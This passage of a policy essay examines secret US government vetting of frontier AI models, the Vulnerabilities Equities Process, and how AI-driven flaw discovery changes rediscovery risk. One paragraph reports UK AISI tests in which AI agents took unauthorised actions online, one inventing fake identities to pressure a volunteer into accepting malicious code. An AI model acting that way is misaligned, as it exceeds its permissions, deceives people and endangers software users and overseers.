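The framework excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed this with three people familiar with the policy. On the day of the company meetings, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that he wanted the world to prefer American open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* also reported his view that conventional regulation would strangle the industry and be out of date within 48 hours.

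Testing before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The administration got Mythos 5 switched off within days, which it could not have done with a model on thousands of private computers. There is still a reasonable case for excluding open models. Many come from Chinese developers who would not send them to the NSA, and the NSA can test any of them after release without permission. The best open models also trail the best closed ones, though the lag is short. If the seven-month gap on AISI's range The Last Ones held, downloadable models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview on that test by about November. Xinhua reported that people familiar with the framework said open models might face review later if they made a breakthrough.

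The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing classified networks with it.

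Kosiba may have had more than testing in mind. On June 5, three days after the order, Trump issued a separate national security memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore has one presidential instruction to help test powerful models and another to use them. Defense One relayed a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos "on an experimental basis" both to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well it could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Evaluating a model against a foreign network tests the model, but it could also be the first stage of an operation.

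By October the NSA had a Super Intelligence Security Center, which appears to be its AI Security Center under a new name. On October 20 it announced that this centre, CAISI, CISA and others had issued guidance on incidents in which AI agents do serious things their users did not intend, especially during testing. The announcement does not mention the classified benchmark, and nobody has said publicly whether the centre runs it.

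The White House became more involved in running CAISI. In about April, the Commerce Secretary invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under the two men. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

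On September 29, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the Treasury Secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3, Reuters reported that under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. The auditors will check the companies, but none of the reported commitments lets anyone see the NSA's benchmark.

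### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including a May 1, 2026, evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted.

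Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask them to reduce its role, but he wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on published tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had shown American businesses the security weaknesses in Chinese models.

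Work on the framework was supposed to explain the pause. The framework was complete by August 1, but the pause continued. In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The October guidance shows that CAISI could still attach its name to advice on how to run tests.

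The framework also stayed secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement, but Cairncross's office still declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

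Britain's AISI continued to publish its test results. On August 4, while the White House was briefing companies privately, AISI disclosed that AI agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent had invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The disclosure was embarrassing for AISI but useful to others running such tests. In December AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Transformer reported that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but the difference in funding doesn't explain why CAISI stopped releasing reports it was already writing.

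### Which secrets are worth keeping

The argument over secrecy often treats the testing system as one thing to hide or reveal. Its parts are quite different.

Few people would want the NSA to publish its test questions. Developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from them which attack methods the NSA worries about and which it has overlooked. Some questions might depend on flaws that the NSA knows about but has not reported. Nobody outside the agency can tell, but such flaws would make good test material because they would not be in a model's training data. Using them in tests would also give the agency another reason to keep them secret.

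Publishing scores is less dangerous, though it could direct attackers to the most useful model. AISI's December report showed that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at breaking into networks, but OpenAI had said much the same by rating the model "Critical", and attackers can't learn how to break into anything from a success rate. Specific results are more worrying. If CAISI announced that a new model was unusually good at finding mistakes in medical imaging software, attackers might target programs like the X-ray one before hospitals could react. CAISI could leave out such details, or withhold them until the software makers had issued patches, and still publish an overall result once the model was on sale.

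Without published results, people outside government agencies and their trusted partners have trouble preparing for attacks. A hospital manager, for example, has to decide whether to take a scanner offline this month to install a patch or wait for a quieter month. It would help to know if a model released last week can do in hours what took skilled attackers weeks, which the agencies and partners may already know. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models "where appropriate". But in August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which models were likely to qualify, so a hospital could not tell which ones to ask for.

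The threshold lies somewhere in between. If the NSA published it, a company might adjust its model to score just below it. But the NSA could describe the threshold in general terms and keep the test tasks classified. OpenAI's public definition of "Critical", for example, is that general and fits in a sentence or two.

A secret threshold also makes mistakes hard to correct. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has wrongly labelled its model has no appeal under the order. A wrong label may do the company little harm, because it can decline to share the model. Setting the threshold too high is worse for the public, because a dangerous model then goes unlabelled, its developer has no reason to complain, and nobody else can see the mistake. AISI's published tests are a partial check, since readers can use them to judge how capable a model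 is, but Washington can cut off AISI's access, as it did in June.

The administration's case for secrecy is weakest for the framework itself. The order already gives the main terms, and most of the rest seems to be procedure. Officials could black out details of how the government stores unreleased models, which could help thieves. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefings would have to decide without knowing the terms whether to opt in. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, argued that criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. There is no public evidence of corruption in the reviews. But the government can help choose which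 companies get a powerful model first, and outsiders cannot check whether it uses that power to do favours.

### Flaws that turn up during a test

The order's testing section contains no rule about software flaws that a model finds while the government has access to it. A model could find such flaws even if testers weren't looking for them. AISI's hardest range had no deliberately planted way in, so a model that breaks into such a network may have found a real flaw in a product that other people use. Testers could also deliberately have the model search real software for flaws, since that is the most direct way to learn whether it can find zero-days.

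According to NIST, CAISI's agreements lead to improvements in the AI developer's own product. In its announcement, NIST does not mention telling other software makers about flaws in their products. A different section of the order creates a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA and other agencies, to validate flaws and coordinate patches, but it does not require government testers to send their findings there.

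The unpublished terms of access might fill part of the gap. The order allows for requirements on "use", so a developer could insist that the government only evaluate an unreleased model and not use it to search other companies' products. Nondisclosure terms could widen the gap, because testers who can't reveal what an unreleased model produced may have to wait before warning a software maker. Glasswing's first confidentiality rules similarly kept partners from sharing what they found. The access logs that Axios described would show who had used the model, but would do little to help trace a flaw unless they also recorded what the model found.

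In the earlier example, the model is due to reach its partners on March 1. On February 3, an NSA tester runs it on a copy of the X-ray program, and the model finds the missing size check. The program's maker, even if it is one of the partners, cannot search with the same model for almost four weeks. The order does not require the NSA to report the flaw or forbid the agency to keep it secret. That decision falls to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the order does not mention.

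## How a government decides to report a flaw or keep it

The US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 so that no agency would decide alone whether to use a flaw it had found. For several years the process barely worked. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalled that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and only internally, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

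The public learned of the process in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use for encryption. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this. To show that the government would have disclosed such a flaw, the office revealed that the government had a formal procedure "biased toward" disclosure.

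The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter, sets out the current rules. It favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

### From submission to decision

To enter the process, a flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known. Any zero-day that the government has found since February 2010 counts as newly discovered. A flaw counts as publicly known once the maker of the affected product is aware of it, even if nobody else is. There is no minimum severity. The agency that knows of the flaw judges whether it meets both conditions. If it does, the agency must submit it as soon as practicable, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.

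If the NSA submits the X-ray flaw on February 3, 2027, the day its tester found it, the process's secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. Those agencies have five more to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and agree with the NSA's recommendation. If one of them objects, experts from both sides have seven business days to resolve the disagreement, until about February 23. The Equities Review Board meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent, so a disputed flaw might wait until March. If the board chooses disclosure, the NSA should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. By then the developer's 50 partners have the model and could have found the flaw themselves.

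Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Defense, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. The Department of Health and Human Services has no permanent seat. Other agencies can join when a flaw concerns them, but only if someone tells them about it. The hospitals would therefore depend mostly on Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

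The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result, and the dispute goes up through the National Security Council's committees. The charter put the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" in charge of the process, but the White House abolished the coordinator's post six months later.

The NSA is the secretariat. It circulates submissions, arranges the discussions, keeps the records and writes the annual report. The role gives it no extra votes, and the NSA is a practical choice because it has cleared staff who understand exploits and probably submits many of the flaws. But it may also have more to lose from disclosure than any other agency, and it keeps the files on every case, including its own.

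The board has choices besides disclosing a flaw or keeping it. It can pass protective advice to selected organisations without revealing the flaw, tell American and allied governments about it at a classified level, restrict how agencies use it, or let the maker know by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. The first two are forms of selective patching. Under the rules, the board could have the military hospitals block malformed images and tell nobody else about the X-ray flaw.

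The board must review a decision to keep a flaw within a year. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting a kept flaw, it must alert the secretariat, and the board's members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose the flaw.

### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter lists the considerations in four groups. The longest group, on defence, includes how widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely others are to discover the flaw. It also includes whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the harm of alerting attackers. This could count against disclosing the X-ray flaw, because 500 of the 3,000 hospitals never patch.

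The second group covers the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police. The board considers whether the flaw helps against high-priority targets, whether another method would get the same result, and whether disclosure would expose intelligence sources or methods. The last two groups cover the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if people found out that the government had known about the flaw.

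The annex gives no weights, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same flaw and both comply. Some of the facts are very hard to establish. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk of its own flaws, because it can count its direct customers but not the resellers and manufacturers who have built its code into medical devices and banking machines. The X-ray company might know of 3,000 hospitals that use its code but not that a scanner manufacturer had copied the image-reading part. The board would know even less, and it could not ask the company without revealing the flaw.

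### Flaws that never reach the board

Paragraph 5.4 of the charter contains the exceptions. The most important concerns agreements with partners, since a non-disclosure agreement or memorandum of understanding can exempt a flaw from the process. A broker who sells the same exploit to several governments will want each of them to keep it secret, and a foreign intelligence service that shares a flaw will usually forbid its ally to pass it on. Sensitive operations can also exempt a flaw.

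Under the published wording, a non-disclosure agreement with a seller or a memorandum with a foreign agency "could" restrict the government's decision about a flaw it covers. Zero Day describes such flaws as simply exempt, but the details are in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether every confidentiality clause removes a flaw from review or only some do. The agency must still record each excluded flaw and report it to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded.

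The exception has a weakness, because an agency helps to write any confidentiality agreement it signs and could accept a strict clause that it did not need. But if a government could not promise secrecy, its allies would withhold some flaws, including ones it would have used for defence.

An agency can also avoid review by not learning how a tool works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino shooters. The bureau then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method but not its technical details.

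Other exceptions are less worrying. Flaws skip the board if they come from security researchers or from the response to a break-in and the government means to disclose them quickly, because there is nothing to debate. Careless settings and the misuse of a product's ordinary features don't count as flaws.

The definition of "publicly known" probably matters more now than it did in 2017. Under the charter, the X-ray flaw in the original example counted as publicly known throughout the 70 days between the researcher's report and the patch. If the NSA had found it then, it could have used it against a foreign clinic, without consulting the board, until the patch arrived. The rule makes sense because the board exists to decide whether to tell the maker, and here the maker already knew. But AI models have filled software companies' queues with flaws the companies know about and haven't fixed, and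 the process does not govern what agencies do with those.

### Thirty-nine flaws in a year

For years the government said only that it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed. The first count came out around the start of 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years.

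Neither figure gives the number of flaws the government kept. The 29 disclosures would mean about 3 flaws kept if the board disclosed 90 percent of that year's new submissions, and 29 kept if it disclosed half. The number also leaves out everything excluded under paragraph 5.4, anything agencies should have submitted and didn't, and flaws kept from earlier years. Neither figure accounts for severity, so an agency could disclose 29 minor flaws, keep three that give access to most of the world's phones, and still accurately report a disclosure rate of 90 percent.

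The 10 reconsiderations show that the government sometimes changes its decision at the yearly review, and that it had for some time kept secret at least 10 flaws in products that other people were using. As Moussouris pointed out, it must have decided at each earlier review that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. The appendix does not explain what changed in 2023. If someone else had found the flaws and begun exploiting them, that would be useful evidence on how safe it is to keep a flaw secret.

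The intelligence agencies do not collect information on how many of the 39 flaws the makers had patched, so the number is "unknown". This is hard to reconcile with the charter, which requires the agency that discloses a flaw to tell the secretariat if the maker ignores it or moves too slowly. Whether a flaw has been patched is also what a hospital would most want to know. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant defence secretary for cyber policy, supports the process but said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that it works only when the company that gets the warning fixes the problem urgently.

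A provision of the U.S. Code enacted in December 2019 requires a classified annual report to Congress on the number of flaws submitted, the number disclosed to each maker, and the number excluded from review, sorted by category. An unclassified appendix must give the total disclosed and the total known to have been patched, and since 2022 the Director of National Intelligence has had to publish it. Zero Day noted that appendices should exist for years back to 2018, but that only the one for 2023 was available. No appendix for a later year seems to have been published, so there is no public figure for any period in which agencies had a model like Mythos.

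### Britain's process

GCHQ's equities process, which it outlined publicly in November 2018, also starts from a preference for disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first. Harder cases go to an Equity Board, which usually has a chair from the NCSC and brings in other departments as needed. The NCSC's chief executive heads a committee that oversees the board, and can refer exceptional cases to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews each kept flaw at least once a year.

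Britain gives its defenders more formal power over the process than the United States does. The NCSC's chief runs the oversight committee, whereas CISA is part of just one of the ten departments involved. But the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, so its chief answers to the head of an agency that uses the flaws. American departments such as Commerce and Treasury don't answer to the NSA and can oppose it more freely.

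Britain also has an outside check that the American process lacks. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies, reviews how GCHQ runs its process. The board's own members and the White House supervise the American process, and Congress sees the totals afterwards.

The British exceptions include flaws that a partner country has already put through a similar review, and flaws in products whose makers no longer support them. Disclosing a flaw of the second kind could still help even if it didn't lead to a patch, because a hospital warned about its unsupported scanner could disconnect the scanner.

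### Three ways an agency learns of a model's finding

Neither process was written with AI models in mind, and a finding can reach an agency in several ways.

The American process applies to a flaw that an NSA analyst finds with a developer's model, just as it does to one found with an older tool or by hand. The White House charter covers cases in which the government "obtains knowledge of" a new flaw, and it binds all agencies, their staff and their contractors. If the NSA used Mythos to find a missing size check in May 2026, it should have submitted the flaw to this process.

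The flaw could still be taken out of the review process for either of two reasons. The software's maker may already know about it, as Microsoft probably did with some of the flaws the NSA found in its products, or the agency may have promised the AI developer confidentiality. Paragraph 5.4 describes agreements with private partners that limit disclosure, and Project Glasswing's original confidentiality terms were such an agreement if they bound the NSA.

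It is also unclear when an agency "obtains knowledge" of something in a model's output. A model might list 400 suspected flaws overnight, some of them false. If an analyst checks only the 20 most useful, the analyst knows about those 20, but whether the agency also knows about the other 380 is open to interpretation. An AI agent could also break into a foreign network and report only what it copied, without anyone at the agency examining the flaw it used. The NSA could then give the same explanation the FBI gave about the iPhone, but it would be much less convincing because the NSA could ask the model or read its logs.

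If the developer finds the flaw itself and tells the agency in confidence, the process may apply, since it should be enough that the government has obtained knowledge of the flaw. However, the charter's next sentence describes its aim as disclosing flaws "discovered by" the government, and a lawyer could cite that wording to argue for a narrow reading. The promise of confidence is a bigger obstacle because it fits the partner exception so closely.

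Whether the board reviews a flaw depends heavily on whom else the developer has told. Suppose Anthropic finds the missing size check and reports it to the X-ray company and the NSA on the same day. The flaw then counts as publicly known under the charter, so the board has no role. If Anthropic tells the NSA on Monday and the company on Friday, the process could apply for four days, which is less time than the agencies have to reply to a submission. If Anthropic tells only the NSA, perhaps because it expects the government to pass the warning on, the partner exception could leave the hospitals exposed without any review. A developer can prevent this by telling the maker first or by giving the agency written permission to disclose.

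The process may also apply to a flaw found during pre-release testing, depending on the terms of access. It covers the NSA as in the first case. It also covers CAISI, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but CAISI has no spying mission and could use the exception for quick disclosure to report the flaw directly to the maker. However, if the nondisclosure terms that the executive order allows cover everything the model produces, they are again an agreement that restricts disclosure.

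A narrower reading is possible, because the developer wants to hide its model, not a mistake in somebody else's X-ray program, and the NSA could report the missing size check without saying how it was found. A sentence in the access agreement would make clear which reading applies. If the flaw is in the developer's own software, the process stops applying once the testers tell the developer.

### A board built for dozens

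The published count suggests that the board handles dozens of flaws a year, or perhaps a few hundred. By May 22, 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws, according to Anthropic's figures in Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. Most of those would never go to the board, because companies found many of them in their own products. But the NSA might find a similar number if it ran the same kind of model on the same amount of code.

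Suppose the NSA confirms 6,000 new flaws in a year, or 500 a month. The monthly meeting might still be enough, because the board needs to discuss only the disputed flaws. If the agencies agreed on 95 percent, the board would have 25 to discuss at each meeting.

The five-day reply period is a worse problem. If the 500 arrived together, Commerce, Energy and Treasury would each have to assess about 100 flaws a day, in products ranging from web browsers to power-station controllers. An agency that can't study a flaw has little basis for objecting to the NSA's recommendation, so the NSA would get its way in most cases without having to argue for it. If the NSA kept even 5 percent, the board would have 300 flaws to review again the following year, on top of the new ones.

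The government could report every flaw to the software's maker by default, unless an agency asked to keep it and gave reasons. The board would then review only those requests. This would fit the charter's preference for disclosure, but it would move the backlog from the board to the software companies. Aspen Digital argues that the bottlenecks are now confirming flaws, maintainers' capacity, and getting patches installed, rather than finding flaws.

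### Objections, bills and changes since 2025

The security company Rapid7 responded to the charter's release with *Welcome transparency on government's process for disclosing vulnerabilities* (2017), which praised the charter's thoroughness but reserved judgement on how it would work in practice. Nine years later, outsiders still have little evidence to judge by. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who obtained and published the 2023 count, told Zero Day that the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the agencies that hack outvote those that defend, or how many decisions follow an appeal.

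Publishing the number of split votes would not help anyone find a kept flaw. The usual reply, that the board can't discuss a kept flaw without giving it away, applies only to individual flaws. Civil liberties groups have also complained that only government agencies take part. An outside member would need a security clearance and could not tell the public much, but could still object. Britain's arrangement shows that an independent judge can look at such decisions without the secrets getting out.

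Some people with offensive hacking experience think the process already does too much. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked at GCHQ, argued in Lawfare in 2016 that it was unsuited to intelligence work. An operation may depend on several flaws used in sequence, so losing one can make the others useless, while rival governments keep the flaws they find. Disclosure can also expose past spying, because a foreign ministry that learns of a flaw can search its old records for signs that someone used it.

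Rob Joyce ran the NSA's hacking unit before he oversaw the charter at the White House. He agreed that the government should keep some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". But he called weighing the risks and benefits "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government", in remarks quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Daniel (2026) recalls in *After the Flood*, written with Jason Healey of Columbia University, that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

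AI weakens part of Aitel and Tait's case, because an agency loses less by giving up an exploit that a model can replace in a day or two than one that took a team months to build. Disclosing a flaw could still expose past operations. Models also make it more likely that someone else will find a flaw that the agency is keeping.

Members of Congress have introduced several bills in response to the objection that the process is a policy and not a law. The best known is the PATCH Act, which senators and representatives from both parties introduced in May 2017, days after the WannaCry attack spread around the world using an exploit stolen from the NSA. It would have created a review board by statute, chaired by the Secretary of Homeland Security, but would not have dictated which flaws to disclose. The bill never got out of committee. The White House published its charter for the process six months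 after the bill was introduced. In January 2018 the House passed a more modest bill that would have required Homeland Security to report on how it disclosed flaws, but the Senate did not pass it.

The reporting rules of 2019 are the only part of the process that Congress has made law. Under the U.S. Code, intelligence agencies must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit to the board. The duty does not cover changes to how the board weighs those flaws, although Zero Day reads it as a duty to report changes to the process in general. If the president told the board to favour keeping flaws, this provision would not require anyone to inform Congress. A defender of the present arrangement could argue that presidents need to adjust the balance in a crisis, and that a statute written in 2017 would have been badly out of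 date by 2026.

Early in 2025, when the new Trump administration was promising more offensive hacking, Healey told Zero Day that he could "easily imagine" the default changing, so that agencies would keep flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the administration has not published a new charter. But outsiders couldn't detect a secret change, at least until another count came out. By September 2026, Healey and Daniel were arguing that the process had to change because of the large number of flaws AI was finding.

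Companies have begun to make similar choices. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that Project Glasswing was one of the first attempts by a private company to run its own, "almost multinational" equities process. The comparison is fair in one respect, since Anthropic decides who learns of a flaw first. But unlike the NSA, Anthropic does not have to weigh a flaw's value for spying against the safety of hospitals.

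## The chance that someone else finds a flaw kept secret

If the NSA keeps the X-ray flaw secret and nobody else ever finds it, the 3,000 hospitals come to no harm. American officials call such a flaw NOBUS, for "nobody but us". Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005, explained the idea to the Washington Post in 2013. He said the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get a flaw fixed if it weakened some encryption but an attacker still needed "four acres of Cray computers" to use it.

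An ordinary software mistake, such as a missing size check, doesn't meet that standard, because anyone who notices it can write an exploit for it or have a model write one. An agency that keeps the flaw secret is therefore risking rediscovery, which is when someone else finds the same flaw independently. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a review board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose. If rediscovery is common, keeping flaws secret leaves American hospitals open to the same hackers the agency spies on.

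### Two measurements from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that a private research group had developed between 2002 and 2016. They thought the collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. For each exploit, they tried to establish whether and when the flaw behind it had become public.

They had good enough dates for 127 of the exploits. They analyzed these using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference to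 how long an exploit lasted, though the sample was small.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of a stockpile other people would discover in a year if its owner removed dead exploits every twelve months. The median was 5.76%, compared with 0.87% for a 90-day period and about 40% if the owner removed nothing for 14 years.

The yearly figure is hard to reconcile with the survival figures. At 5.76% a year, about 9% of exploits should be dead after eighteen months, but in the survival analysis a quarter were. An average life of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of about 13%, if the risk is constant. The most likely reason for the gap is that the yearly figure covers a larger group, including exploits whose status RAND could not determine and some that had stopped working because programmers rewrote the code. The yearly figure is also a median of rates that varied widely from year to year.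 The often-quoted 5.7% is therefore the more reassuring of two rates that the same data support.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records instead. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, while in OpenSSL only 2 of 57 flaws were rediscovered. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

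These records miss many rediscoveries. Once a patch is public, hardly anyone reports the same flaw again, so the count covers only the weeks or months before the patch. Some projects also kept poor records. Google and a Finnish company found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only Google's researcher, so even this famous rediscovery isn't in the data. Other errors push the rate up. Researchers look for flaws where they see colleagues finding them, so some discoveries counted as independent weren't fully independent. The first version of the paper also gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing software.

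The two studies measured different things. RAND studied exploits for flaws that professionals had chosen for use in operations, mostly in closed-source products such as Microsoft's, and counted only public rediscoveries. Herr and his colleagues counted any two people who reported the same flaw in popular open-source software, much of which carried cash rewards for finding flaws. Their paper also cites figures from the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, which show that the most severe flaws had duplicates 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next level down. If agencies keep mainly the flaws that are hardest to find, RAND's lower rate is probably closer to the rate for their flaws. Herr and his colleagues declined to apply their own rates to the NSA's stock because nobody outside the agency knows what is in it.

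Neither study could detect the rediscoveries that matter most, in which a foreign service or criminal group finds the flaw and tells nobody. Such groups may want the same kinds of flaws as the NSA and search for them in similar ways, so they may find the same flaws more often than public researchers do. Both studies also date from before AI could find flaws at scale, when people searched by hand or with older automatic tools.

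### What a faster search would do

A simple formula shows how much the search effort matters:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−krt)

P(t) is the chance that someone else finds the flaw within t years, r is the yearly rate of discovery at the old level of searching, and k is the factor by which searching has grown since then. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every day. RAND made the same assumption in its survival analysis because its data seemed to fit that pattern.

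A 5.7% chance in one year gives an r of about 0.059. With no growth in searching, the chance over three years is 16%, and an official might reasonably accept that for a valuable source of intelligence. If searching grows tenfold, the chance is about 44% in one year and 83% in three. Higher starting rates give worse odds:

| Starting rate | 1 year, k = 1 | 3 years, k = 1 | 1 year, k = 10 | 3 years, k = 10 |
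|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly share | 6% | 16% | 44% | 83% |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life | 13% | 35% | 77% | 99% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 11% | 29% | 68% | 97% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 22% | 52% | 92% | over 99% |

The rows for Chrome and Android are rough, because makers usually patch reported flaws well before a year is out.

Nobody has measured k, but ten is a reasonable guess for popular software. Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's private security list, as saying that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by April 2026, most of them correct. That is more than a tenfold rise, although the number of reports doesn't directly measure effort, and some of these were duplicates.

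The formula also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which overstates the risk. Suppose one flaw in ten is easy, with a 40% chance of discovery each year, and the rest are hard, with a chance of just under 2%. The average is still 5.7%. With ten times as much searching, others would find nearly all the easy flaws within a year but only 17% of the hard ones. That is about 26% of all flaws, compared with 44% under the formula. After three years, the figures would be 49% and 83%. An agency that could tell the two kinds apart could report the easy flaws and keep the hard ones fairly safely. But RAND looked for traits that predicted which flaws would stay secret for a long time and found none.

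### Whether models find the same flaws

More searching threatens the NSA's secret only if someone finds the same flaw.

People looking for flaws in the Linux kernel keep finding the same ones. Tarreau said the list was seeing duplicates every day, "something that never happened before". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, reported duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix, in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). The same month, a parallel discovery forced the early disclosure of a Linux flaw, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature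 Linux LPE disclosure*.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. If the kernel's developers are right, an agency that finds a Linux flaw with a commercial model should expect others to find it within days or weeks, and a yearly review of flaws kept secret would come too late.

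Other projects see less of this. Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, software that lets different kinds of computers share files, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once. That is still well above the 12.7% that Herr and his colleagues found overall. A security vendor in the same discussion, ROI AI (2026), had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If a third of that project's bugs had duplicates, the chance of twelve reports in a row without one would be less than 1%. But the project may not have checked them all yet, and the vendor had its own work to defend.

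All of these are impressions based on what people chose to report, a problem that controlled comparisons avoid. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom* (2026) ran 24 configurations of models and settings twice each. The runs found 265 confirmed security flaws. At least two models found 227 of these, or 86%, and only one model found each of the other 38. But repeat runs of the same model found partly different flaws, with an overlap of 35% to 83%, so an attacker who misses a flaw on one search may find it on the next.

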